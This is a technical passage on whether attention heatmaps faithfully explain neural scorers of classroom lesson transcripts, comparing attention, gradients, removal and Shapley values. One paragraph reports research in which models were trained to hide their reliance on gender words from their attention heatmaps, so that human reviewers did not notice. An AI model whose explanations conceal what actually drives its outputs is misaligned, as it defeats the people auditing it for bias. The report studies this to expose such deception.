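Gradient-weighted attention brings the rest of the model back in. It multiplies each weight by the gradient of the output y with respect to that weight, which is the rate at which the output would change if the weight increased slightly:

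gᵢ = aᵢ × ∂y/∂aᵢ

In the linear scorer, this rate is w·hᵢ. The method therefore recovers the contributions of 0.06, −0.30 and 0.30 exactly, signs included.

Most scorers are not linear. Hou and colleagues' final networks each have three layers, with a function between layers that sets negative numbers to zero, so the gradient for one utterance depends on the rest of the lesson. A gradient also describes only small changes. If a scorer is 99% confident in a 2, the first and tenth recall questions may both have gradients near zero, even though together they are the reason for the 2.

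Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combined this idea with rollout. Their method works backwards from a chosen output and computes a relevance score and a gradient for every attention weight. It multiplies the two and discards negative products, so the final heatmap shows only what supported the chosen output. It then averages over the heads and multiplies the layers together as rollout does.

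Liu and colleagues included most of these repairs in their polarity test. They also measured how well each method's ranking matched the effects of removing inputs:

| Method | Wrong direction, single attention layer | Wrong direction, transformers | Rank correlation with removal effects, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 43% | 47% | 0.00 |
| Raw attention | 31% | 45% | 0.36 |
| Corrected for vector length | 24% | 42% | 0.14 |
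| Rollout | – | 43% | 0.11 |
| Weight × gradient, last layer | 7% | 29% | 0.13 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | – | 27% | 0.30 |
| Weight × gradient, all layers | – | 21% | 0.43 |

Gradients help with direction. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, multiplying raw attention by only the sign of the gradient cut the errors from 31% to 16%, and using the full gradient cut them to 2%. Results were worse for transformers, where even the best method got the direction wrong for about one top-ranked input in five, and several repairs ranked the inputs less accurately than raw attention did. Liu and colleagues also found that errors increased as they added layers to the simpler models, so a method that works well on a small scorer may do worse on a deep one.

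To use gradients on a scorer like Hou and colleagues', a designer has to choose an output to explain. One option is the probability of the predicted rating, whose gradient would show which lines supported a rating of 2. Another is the expected rating, which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities. Its gradient would show which lines pushed the rating up or down, which is probably closer to what a teacher wants to know.

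### One set of weights for three ratings

This choice of output also matters because Hou and colleagues' three ratings share one set of attention weights, and therefore one raw heatmap.

Two ratings with the same attention weights can still depend on an utterance in opposite ways. Suppose the invented segment also gets a rating for Explanations, with the same weights but with w·h values of −0.1, 0.4 and 1.0. The contributions are then −0.06, 0.12 and 0.10. "What is this formula called?" lowers the rating for Questioning and raises the one for Explanations, but the heatmap would show it in the same shade for both.

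Correcting for vector length does not help, and neither do rollout and flow, because none of them uses the final networks. Chefer and colleagues point out that rollout gives the same result for an input regardless of which output it is supposed to explain. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) makes the same point, although it credits rollout with closely tracking how a transformer routes information. Even within a single rating, the heatmap cannot distinguish the evidence for a 2 from the evidence for a 3.

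Gradient-weighted attention can produce a separate heatmap for each rating from the same trained model. Training a separate model for each rating would also give each its own attention weights, but those weights would still not show whether a part of the input raised or lowered the rating. Hou and colleagues got a small gain in agreement from separate models, mostly on Nature of Discourse, with no gain on Questioning.

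### Attention sinks

Sometimes a large weight means that a head is adding almost nothing. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of "attention sinks", tokens that receive a disproportionate share of attention but carry little information. In LLaMA and other well-known language models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of the heads.

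The usual explanation is that attention weights must sum to one, so a head that responds only to a particular feature still has to distribute its full weight when that feature is absent. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe a head in the language model Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. When the preceding token is not an apostrophe, the head puts its weight on the marker that opens the text. This marker has the shortest value vector, so the head's output is close to zero and has little effect on the rest of the model's computation.

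*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require this behaviour. In the paper's task, a model must output the average of the preceding vectors when a trigger appears and zero everywhere else. To do this with almost no error, a single layer of ordinary attention must put nearly all its weight on the first token wherever there is no trigger. In a deeper model, at least one layer must do so at some position. A variant of attention whose weights need not sum to one can solve the task without a sink. The task is artificial, but the proof makes it unlikely that sinks are just a flaw that better training would remove.

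Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are also useful because they limit mixing. When they changed a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through Gemma 7B if they had removed the opening marker. Their theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models. In the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt went to the opening marker. The first position suits this role in models that process text from left to right. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first token cannot draw on any later one, so attention never changes its vector.

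In BERT and similar models, which process text in both directions, the attention sinks are often punctuation or the marker that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vector tends to be shorter when its weight is larger (rank correlation −0.69), so the two largely cancel out. When they accounted for vector length, separators and punctuation contributed little despite their large weights.

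An attention sink can make a heatmap misleading. If the first utterance in a segment receives 80% of the weight, the other 199 average about 0.001 each, and a heatmap scaled by the largest weight shows only one dark line. The summary position can also be the sink. If 95% of its weight goes to itself, only 5% is left for the transcript, but if the designer drops that self-weight and rescales the rest, the heatmap looks the same as if the utterances had received all the weight. Hou and colleagues do not report how their scorer distributes its weights, so either problem is possible.

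Sinks are easy to exclude if they are always the same tokens. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) examines a translation model whose sinks are language tags and punctuation, which software can filter out by name. Filtering by position is riskier in a lesson, because a 16-minute segment usually begins partway through and its first utterance may be a real question. Correcting for vector length is safer, because it reduces the weight of any input that adds little, whatever its position. Rollout and flow lack this correction, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that both would favour early tokens in models that process text from left to right.

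Some sinks may also carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent evidence that sinks in models that handle both images and text can encode information about the whole input and influence the model's output. A designer who hides a sink should therefore at least show how much weight it received, so that a teacher knows whether the coloured lines account for 95% of the weight or 5%.

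## The dispute over attention as explanation

An utterance can receive a large attention weight and still hardly affect the rating. Experiments can test how often this happens in trained models, but researchers have disagreed since 2019 about what the results show. The early experiments mostly used recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, with a single attention layer near the end. These networks are therefore closer to a scorer with pooling attention than to Hou and colleagues' scorer, which uses self-attention.

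### The case against

If attention weights explain predictions, they should roughly agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and moving the weight to different words should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested both expectations in *Attention is not Explanation*, using ten datasets that included film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. Their main model was a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions, so the vector for each word can carry information from the whole text. For comparison, they used a simpler model that processes each word separately.

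They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated ones have a τ of about 0. These are the averages for four of the datasets, with a range where the two categories in a dataset gave different figures:

| Task | Attention and gradients, recurrent network | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent network | Attention and gradients, word-by-word model |
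|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball post | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

A τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients rank about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Attention in the recurrent network is therefore only a weak indicator of importance. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention. The much higher figures for the word-by-word model suggest that most of the disagreement arises because the recurrent network mixes information between words.

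Jain and Wallace acknowledge that this measure counts every pair of words, including the many pairs in which neither word matters. A reader of a heatmap looks only at the darkest words, and agreement on those could be better than the averages suggest.

In their other experiments, they changed the weights but not the word vectors. For each text, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. One film review had a predicted probability of 0.01 of being positive, and the heatmap made "waste" stand out, as a human reader would expect. Shuffling the review's weights typically moved the prediction by only 0.006. Predictions for many other texts also changed little, even for some in which a single word had a very large weight.

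They also searched, text by text, for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own while moving the prediction by no more than 0.01. For the same review, the search produced a heatmap that highlighted "was" and left the prediction at 0.01. The search succeeded for many texts in most of the datasets. The main exception was the records of patients whom the model had identified as diabetic. A few words in those records probably indicated the diagnosis, and moving weight off those words changed the prediction.

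Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test, asking only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, regardless of what information those vectors contain from other words. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one and reran the final step of the model. Their networks, which resembled Yang and colleagues' two-level network, predicted the star ratings of reviews or the topics of questions.

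Part of the result supports using attention as an explanation. Removing the sentence with the largest attention weight nearly always changed the predicted probabilities more than removing a random sentence, and in the exceptions the two sentences usually had similar weights. But in 84 to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the predicted category, even though the documents averaged only 4 to 16 sentences.

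Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another until the predicted category changed. They removed them in order of attention weight, gradient, or the product of the two, or in random order. Attention order often changed the category after fewer removals than random order did. However, in every model that mixed context into its vectors, the documents where gradient order needed fewer removals than attention order outnumbered those where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. In the networks that pooled hundreds of words directly, they often had to remove a large share of the words, and in some cases the median share was close to all of them.

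The late change in category is partly a property of the documents. If twenty sentences show that a question is about sport, removing ten of them leaves ten, so no ranking could change the category quickly. The comparison with gradients, however, counts against attention, because it shows that removing smaller sets was enough to change the category and that ranking by attention did not identify them. In models that do not mix information between words, far fewer removals were needed, and attention did about as well as gradients or better.

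### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights with a layer trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had disconnected that layer and picked new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers one possible explanation of a prediction, so finding another does not refute it.

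"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes four checks of whether attention can serve as an explanation. The simplest is to train the same network with equal attention weights on all words. This made almost no difference to performance on the two news datasets. The paper remarks that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and excludes both datasets as test cases.

Another check gave the recurrent network's weights to a word-by-word model, which cannot see context. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help. The table shows the F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right:

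| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews | Single sentences from reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| Recurrent network, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.879 | 0.822 |
| Word-by-word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Word-by-word, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Word-by-word, the recurrent network's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
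| Word-by-word, an adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The borrowed weights worked better than the ones the word-by-word model learned itself, so they contain information about which words matter for the task.

The last row comes from a fairer version of Jain and Wallace's search. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second network, the adversary, to match the first one's predictions while putting its attention weights on different words. It had to use one set of parameters for the whole dataset. They measured the difference between two sets of weights on a scale from 0 (identical weights) to 0.69 (entirely different words). On film reviews, one adversary's weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.405, while its predictions differed by only 0.014 and its F1 score was 0.906. The differences in weights were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found, and on three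 of the four datasets adversarial weights were much less useful to the word-by-word model.

In the remaining check, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same network eight times from different random starting points. The weights stayed fairly similar on the single sentences but varied a great deal for patients without diabetes. They conclude that the alternative weights Jain and Wallace found for these patients are less remarkable than they seemed. This is a fair point about the experiment, but the variation is a problem for anyone who wants to use the heatmap. If retraining a scorer on the same lessons moves the dark shading to different lines, the teacher's feedback depends partly on the random starting point.

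### How far the reply succeeds

Attention weights may help explain a score even when other weights would produce the same one. Suppose a segment contains ten recall questions, any four of which are enough for a 2, and the model puts most of its weight on four of them. Moving that weight to four others would still give a 2, but the original heatmap would correctly identify four questions that support the rating. A teacher would be wrong to conclude from it that the other six did not matter, or that rewording the four highlighted questions would raise the score.

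"An" explanation is therefore enough for some purposes, such as showing a teacher examples of what the model counted. A teacher can't use it to decide what to change, because that requires knowing what score the model would give without the highlighted lines. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that the adversarial attention weights should worry anyone who looks to attention for the one true, faithful explanation of a prediction.

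The shuffling experiment is harder to rebut than the search for alternative weights. If nearly any arrangement of the weights gives the same prediction, their actual arrangement made little difference to it, even if the model would never have produced the shuffled weights itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter can reply that attention was unnecessary in some of these tasks, but then the right response is to discard the heatmap. The success of the borrowed weights shows that they identify words useful for the task, but not that the recurrent network relied on those words for a particular prediction.

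Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, answered the objection that no real model produces misleading attention weights. They trained models to give almost no attention to chosen words while still relying on them. One recurrent network classified physicians as surgeons or non-surgeons from their biographies, using data in which gender was a useful clue. With ordinary training, it put 50.3% of its attention on words that reveal gender and was right 96.4% of the time. The altered version put 0.08% of its attention on those words and was equally accurate. When the words were removed from the text, accuracy fell to 93.3%, so the altered model must still have been using them. Three students shown heatmaps from an altered model never suspected that gender had influenced a prediction.

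In a related task, where pronouns revealed the answer, Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on the pronouns to exactly zero in a trained recurrent network. The network still got more than 99% of cases right, because the vectors of neighbouring words already contained the information from the pronouns.

Ordinary training isn't designed to hide anything, so these models show only that this can happen, not how often it does. They matter most when someone wants to use a heatmap as evidence that a scorer is unbiased. Hardy found racial biases in models that rate teaching. If a scorer relied on students' dialect, the words that reveal dialect could still appear pale on the heatmap.

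### When attention works better

Vashishth and colleagues argued in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) that whether attention weights explain a model's output depends on the task. Tutek and Šnajder report in *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) that Vashishth and colleagues could replace the learned weights without hurting performance when the input was a single text. But for tasks that involve two texts, such as answering a question about a passage, *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) describes evidence that attention weights are essential to explaining a model's reasoning.

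This is probably because the question supplies the query, so the weights add information that the passage's vectors may lack, namely which part of the passage is relevant to that question. Pooling attention over a single text has no such question, so each vector's relevance number depends on that vector alone. Rating a lesson usually involves a single text, so attention weights are less likely to explain the rating.

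Tutek and Šnajder also explained why shuffling the weights changes so little. When the final step is linear, the output is a weighted average of the outputs each vector would give on its own. If every vector alone would give a score of about 2, the average is about 2 whatever the weights. They found something close to this in recurrent networks, where even a neutral word's vector could contain nearly all the information needed to produce the network's output. In news articles that the network classified correctly, a single word's vector gave the right category an average probability of 0.887, where 0.5 would mean undecided.

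They addressed this by keeping each vector closer to the word it represents, for example by penalising the distance between the two during training. This reduced the average probability on news articles to 0.615. On film reviews, shuffling the weights now lowered the model's F1 score by 43.3 points instead of 13.4. The F1 score with unshuffled weights fell only slightly, from 88.3 to 87.1.

These figures show that the weights came to matter more, but not that they rank the words correctly. Tutek and Šnajder define a faithful set of weights partly by whether it picks out words a human reader would call relevant, which Jacovi and Goldberg would count as plausibility. The benefit may also shrink in deeper models. In a preliminary test of models with three recurrent layers on film reviews, shuffling the weights lowered performance by 1.4 points in the ordinary model and 21.3 points in the version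 with the penalty.

In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) took a related approach. Their models learn one number for each word in the vocabulary, the same in every context, and multiply the word's contribution by it. The two tested three versions of this method on five datasets with five kinds of network, including BERT, by removing words until the predicted category changed.

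The method mainly improved rankings based on attention multiplied by its gradient. With one of the two attention formulas tested, the simplest version of the method lowered the share of words that had to be removed to change a decision from 32% to 17% when words were ranked this way, but only from 44% to 39% when they were ranked by raw attention. Raw attention also became worse at finding the single most important word, since removing its top choice changed 7.3% of decisions instead of 8.4%. A designer who adopted this method but coloured the transcript by raw attention weights would lose most of the benefit.

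Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that their best attention-based ranking beat three methods that do not use attention in 40 of 50 comparisons. But they applied those three methods to models without the extra word scores, so both the explanation method and the model differed. The word scores also helped the other methods in most cases. The approach does not carry over easily to whole utterances, because a vocabulary of words is finite and most utterances in a lesson occur only once. Tutek and Šnajder's penalty would be easier to adapt, by keeping each utterance's vector close to the vector it had before mixing.

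Models can also be trained to attend to what people highlight. *CAMAL* (2026) trains image models to attend to the regions marked in segmentation masks, which outline objects. Removing the most attended regions then lowered the models' confidence more sharply than it did with an earlier method. A classroom scorer could be trained similarly on the passages that observers highlighted in the German lessons, though there may be too few of them. Such training could also produce a heatmap that resembles a human rater's highlights while the model still bases its scores on something else, so the removal test would be essential.

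### The case for using other methods

Bastings and Filippova questioned the premise of the dispute in *The Elephant in the Interpretability Room* (2020). People who display attention usually want to know which inputs mattered most to a prediction. Saliency methods, such as gradients and leave-one-out, are meant to show this and take account of the whole computation from input to output, while attention weights describe one step in the middle. Bastings and Filippova therefore asked why anyone would defend attention for this purpose when other methods already serve it. They still saw a use for it in studying how the attention layer itself works.

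Lopardo and colleagues' mathematical analysis supports using saliency methods instead of attention weights for simple models, where the attention weight is only one part of a word's influence. Serrano and Smith's comparison with gradients also supports this. But saliency methods require extra computation, and Neely and colleagues found that they disagree with one another. The argument is strongest against displaying raw attention weights, and it leaves room for using attention to compute a better estimate of a word's influence, as more recent work has done.

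### Calibrating attention against removals

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, accept that some attention heads are informative about influence and others are not. Instead of averaging all the heads, they learn how much to rely on each one. The score for a sentence i is

τᵢ = Σ θₕ Aₕᵢ

Here Aₕᵢ is the attention that head h gives to the sentence while the model writes its answer, and θₕ is that head's learned coefficient. The sum covers every head in every layer.

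To learn the coefficients, they remove each part of the input with a probability of one half and record how the probability of the model's original answer changes. They then choose the coefficients whose scores best predict these changes. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, explaining a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run.

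Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on three language models with 400 examples from each dataset. It consistently beat averaged attention and a gradient method, and it performed about as well as fitting a separate estimate to each example using many removals, which takes at least 32 runs per example. Averaged attention did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini, but the calibrated version worked well there. The coefficients also carried over to other datasets, and from single words to whole sentences, which are closer in size to utterances.

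Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, extended the idea to models that reason about images. They removed regions of the image and compared the measured effects with each method's scores. These are their averages for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking:

| Method | Correlation with measured effects | Drop after removing the top five regions | Seconds per ten tokens |
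|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Input gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| Best gradient-based method by correlation | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Calibrated attention | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

The drop is in the log probability of the model's own output. Random scores should have a correlation near zero, but theirs was 0.31, which suggests that this measure overstates how well every method performs. The comparison between methods is still clear. Averaged attention was only a little better than random, while calibrated attention matched the best gradient-based method with about a hundredth of the computation.

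*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) also found that averaged attention reveals little about a model's behavior. A language model was instructed not to use a particular word. Its average attention to that word in the instruction was 0.011 when it used the word anyway and 0.012 when it didn't. If the relevant difference lies in a few attention heads, averaging would hide it.

A designer also cannot test one scorer and assume that the result holds elsewhere. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) examined models that detect fake voices. With the same attention mechanism, attention correlated with measured effects at 0.62 in one test condition and at −0.28 (not statistically significant) in another. The heatmaps were stable in both conditions, so a heatmap that looks much the same from run to run can still be unfaithful.

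Calibration provides only limited evidence for attention as an explanation. The weights across many heads contain enough information to predict the effects of removing utterances, but only after someone has measured many removals and fitted the coefficients. Any problems with the removals therefore affect the result too. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that an explanation is faithful only if its scores predict the effects of changes to the input and the model's training prepared it for inputs changed in that way. A scorer trained on complete lessons may respond strangely to a transcript with half the utterances missing, and coefficients fitted to those responses would describe its behaviour on transcripts unlike the ones teachers submit.

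### A scorer that pools hundreds of utterances

The problem of alternative weights is worse for longer segments. Even when only one set of pooling weights gives a particular segment vector, many sets can give the same score, which is what the teacher sees. If the final step is linear and produces one number, the 200 weights must meet only two constraints, summing to one and giving the same score, so they can vary in 198 independent directions without changing it. Wiegreffe and Pinter would point out that the attention layer could not produce most of these alternatives. Still, the score alone does little to determine which lines are dark in the heatmap.

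The rubric adds to the difficulty because the evidence for a Questioning rating is spread over the whole segment. Attention did best where a few distinctive words determined the answer, as in the records of diabetic patients. Serrano and Smith's results suggest that removing the darkest line would seldom change a Questioning rating, and that a designer might have to remove a large part of the lesson to change it. A heatmap would better suit a rating that depended on rare, distinctive events, such as a teacher shouting at a student.

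A designer could also use the experiments from the dispute to check a heatmap before showing it to anyone. The designer could retrain the scorer with equal weights. If its agreement with human raters does not fall, the heatmap has nothing to explain. Retraining from several random starting points would show whether the ten darkest lines stay the same, which they may not with only 367 segments in total. Shuffling the weights within a segment would show whether their placement affects the rating. With pooling attention, the designer can also pass each utterance's vector through the final step on its own, as Tutek and Šnajder did with words. If "Turn to page 12" alone yields the same 2 as the whole lesson, its vector already encodes the lesson's rating, and the weight on it is weak evidence about the utterance itself.

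A scorer that passes these checks could still benefit from calibration. Hou and colleagues' scorer would need at most 60 coefficients, one for each row of the summary position's self-attention weights. Learning them from 32 removals for each of about 294 training segments would take roughly 9,400 runs of a fairly small model. Fitting the coefficients separately to Questioning and Explanations would also give each rating its own heatmap. Training the scorer on transcripts with randomly missing utterances would make the transcripts used in the removals more similar to its training data.

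Calibration saves the most compute when each run takes a lot of it or there are many lessons to explain. A designer can measure the effect of leaving out each utterance in a 200-utterance segment with 200 extra runs. On a small scorer, these runs would take little enough compute that the designer may not need attention weights.

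## Other ways to credit utterances with a score

The most direct alternative to an attention heatmap is to colour each utterance by its leave-one-out score, which is how much the predicted rating changes when the scorer runs without that utterance. A teacher could then learn that the prediction would have been 0.2 points lower without "Why does that work?" Gradients and Shapley values are other ways to calculate each utterance's share in the score, called its attribution. A designer can also build a scorer that adds up a separate score for each utterance, or have a language model write out its reasons.

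### Removal

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) treats 26 explanation methods as variations on removing inputs. They differ in how they remove an input, which output they measure and how they condense the results into one number per input.

It is hard to remove an utterance without disturbing the rest of the transcript. Deleting a teacher's question leaves the student's answer with no question before it, and the score may change because the exchange is now odd rather than because the question is gone. The NCTE transcripts contain many gaps marked as inaudible, so for a scorer trained on them, replacing the line with that marker might disturb the prediction less. If the scorer also uses sound, as Hou and colleagues' best version does, the question is still in the recording after it is deleted from the text. Silencing the matching ten seconds would remove it, along with anything else people said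 in that time.

Removal works even for ratings from a commercial language model, but leaving out each of 200 utterances in turn would require sending a 4,000-word segment about 200 times, or about 800,000 words in total. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that such models can also give different outputs for identical inputs. A designer would therefore have to repeat the runs to tell a small effect from noise.

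The main weakness of removing one utterance at a time is that it can give no credit to redundant utterances. Suppose a lesson contains two questions that ask for a justification, and either is enough to raise the predicted score from 2 to 3. Removing just one leaves the score at 3, so both questions get an attribution of zero. A lesson full of good questions could therefore have a blank heatmap. Removing two utterances at a time would catch this case, but a lesson with 200 utterances has 19,900 pairs to test.

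### Gradients

Gradient-weighted attention uses the gradient for each attention weight, but a designer can also leave the weights aside and take the gradient for each utterance's vector. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all utterances at once, so this is by far the cheapest method, but it requires access to the network. Saliency uses the gradient itself as the attribution. Input-times-gradient multiplies it by the utterance's vector hᵢ, where f is the score:

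Aᵢ = hᵢ · ∂f/∂hᵢ

Both fail where the score has levelled off. In the example with two questions, let x₁ and x₂ run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), so that the score is 2 + min(x₁ + x₂, 1). With both questions present, a slight change to either makes no difference, and both attributions are zero again. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, identified this flaw and proposed integrated gradients to fix it. Their method starts from a baseline input b, which represents the absence of information, and averages the gradients along a straight line from there to the real input:

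IGᵢ = (hᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(h − b))/∂hᵢ dt

In the example, the score climbs over the first half of the line and stays flat over the second. The average gradient for each question is 0.5, so each gets half a point. Integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the real score and the baseline's score, here 3 − 2 = 1. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral, although one translation model needed up to 1,000. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the total matches the difference in scores and adding steps if it doesn't.

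The choice of baseline can change whether a lesson looks good or bad. For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" suggests vectors of zeros, because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, though it acknowledges that no real text looks like this. It also recommends a baseline with a prediction near zero, which a scorer on a scale from 1 to 4 can't provide. Suppose a lesson scores 2.0 and the zero baseline scores 2.4. The attributions then add up to the difference, −0.4, and the transcript may look like a list of faults. If the designer instead uses the average utterance vector and that baseline scores 1.7, the attributions add up to +0.3, and the same lesson looks mostly good. A display should therefore show the teacher which baseline it uses.

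Wang (2024), in *Opening the Black Box*, applied all three gradient methods to the words in classroom talk. A BERT model classified student utterances by "talk move", the role an utterance plays in the discussion, and was right 78% of the time. In correctly classified utterances, Wang then set to zero up to five of the tokens that each method ranked highest. Accuracy fell further than after random deletion with all three methods, and it fell furthest with integrated gradients. The test may favour integrated gradients because that method's baseline also consisted of zeros. The test used utterances of ten tokens or more, each with its own label, so it does not show how well gradients would divide one rating among 200 utterances.

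### Shapley values

A Shapley value also compares scores with and without an utterance, but it does so for every possible selection of the other utterances. Imagine adding a lesson's utterances to an empty transcript one at a time and crediting each with the change in score when it arrives. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

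Here n is the number of utterances, S runs over all sets of utterances that do not include i, and f(S) is the score when only the utterances in S are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the utterances in which exactly those in S come before i.

Suppose a segment has just two utterances, "Why does that work?" and "Can you convince Lena?" The model predicts 2.0 with neither, 2.6 with only the first, 2.1 with only the second and 3.0 with both.

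| Order | Credit for "Why does that work?" | Credit for "Can you convince Lena?" |
|---|---|---|
| "Why" first | 2.6 − 2.0 = 0.6 | 3.0 − 2.6 = 0.4 |
| "Convince" first | 3.0 − 2.1 = 0.9 | 2.1 − 2.0 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The two values add up to the full rise of 1.0. Removing each question separately from the complete segment would give 0.9 and 0.4. These add up to 1.3 because both include the benefit of having the questions together.

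Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the attributions add up to the prediction, absent inputs get no attribution, and an input's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before in every combination. Integrated gradients rest on different conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness and supply new proofs.

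Both methods are therefore principled, but they can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, where both numbers rise from a baseline of 0, one to 1 and the other to 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the number that reaches 1, because it is the smaller one at every step from the baseline. Shapley values split the credit equally, because raising either number alone leaves the result at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

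Cost is the obvious problem. Exact Shapley values require a score for every subset, and 200 utterances have about 10⁶⁰ subsets. Sampling random orders is cheaper. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) puts the cost at the number of orders times the number of inputs, so 100 orders would take about 20,000 runs. Lundberg and Lee's own estimator, Kernel SHAP, makes better use of each run. It scores many subsets and fits a linear model that predicts the score from which utterances were present. If each subset of size k gets the weight

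(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of subsets of that size, the coefficients of the linear model are the Shapley values. With 200 utterances, about a quarter of the total weight falls on subsets of ten utterances or fewer, which look like no lesson the scorer has ever seen.

The runs take much less computation when sentence vectors are the features, as in Bueno and colleagues' work. Their fine-tuned models encode each sentence separately, combine the vectors with pooling attention and predict the rating with a linear step. To leave out a sentence, the software can swap its vector for a neutral one and rerun only the last two steps. Each vector also describes only one sentence, so the credit goes to the right sentence, which is less certain in Hou and colleagues' scorer. Bueno and colleagues do not specify the estimator or the neutral vector. They averaged the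 absolute values from several runs before ranking the sentences, so the ranking shows how much a sentence mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the rating.

Because the estimates come from samples, some lines may be coloured by chance. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert, 2020) gives ways to detect when the estimates have settled and to calculate their uncertainty, which a designer could use to leave doubtful lines white. A deeper problem is that Kernel SHAP usually treats the inputs as independent, so its subsets include answers without their questions. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) offers better approximations, but applying them to a lesson would require a model of what else people might have said at each point.

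Grouping utterances may be more practical. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies Shapley values to financial text, suggests combining inputs into structured groups. A designer could divide a segment into ten episodes, each consisting of a question and the talk that follows it. Calculating exact Shapley values would then take only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs, and answers would stay with their questions. The teacher would see which episodes affected the score, but not which lines within them.

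### Scorers whose parts add up

In *Automated Evaluation of Classroom Instructional Support with LLMs and BoWs*, Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch (2023) built the score from individual utterances, which avoided the problem of dividing it up afterwards. Their system predicts the Instructional Support domain of CLASS for 15-minute sessions with young children. For each utterance, one version prompts the language model Llama 2 with a set of yes-or-no questions (eleven for pre-kindergarten), such as whether the utterance would "ask students to explain their reasoning". The probability of each "yes" becomes a feature. Another version counts 300 common words and phrases, plus question marks and total words. Both versions sum each feature over the session and feed the standardised totals to a linear model, trained with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero.

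The contribution of a single utterance, which they call its marginal score, is then simple to calculate:

Δ = Σⱼ (wⱼ / sⱼ) xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the utterance's value on feature j, wⱼ is that feature's coefficient and sⱼ is its standard deviation across the training sessions. In a model like this, removal, input-times-gradient and Shapley values all give the same result if the baseline is an empty transcript. Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch plotted the marginal scores over the 15 minutes, coloured from blue (lowest) to orange (highest), and labelled the top and bottom four utterances. "What are we talking about this week?" was near the top and "Please don't put your feet on her" was near the bottom.

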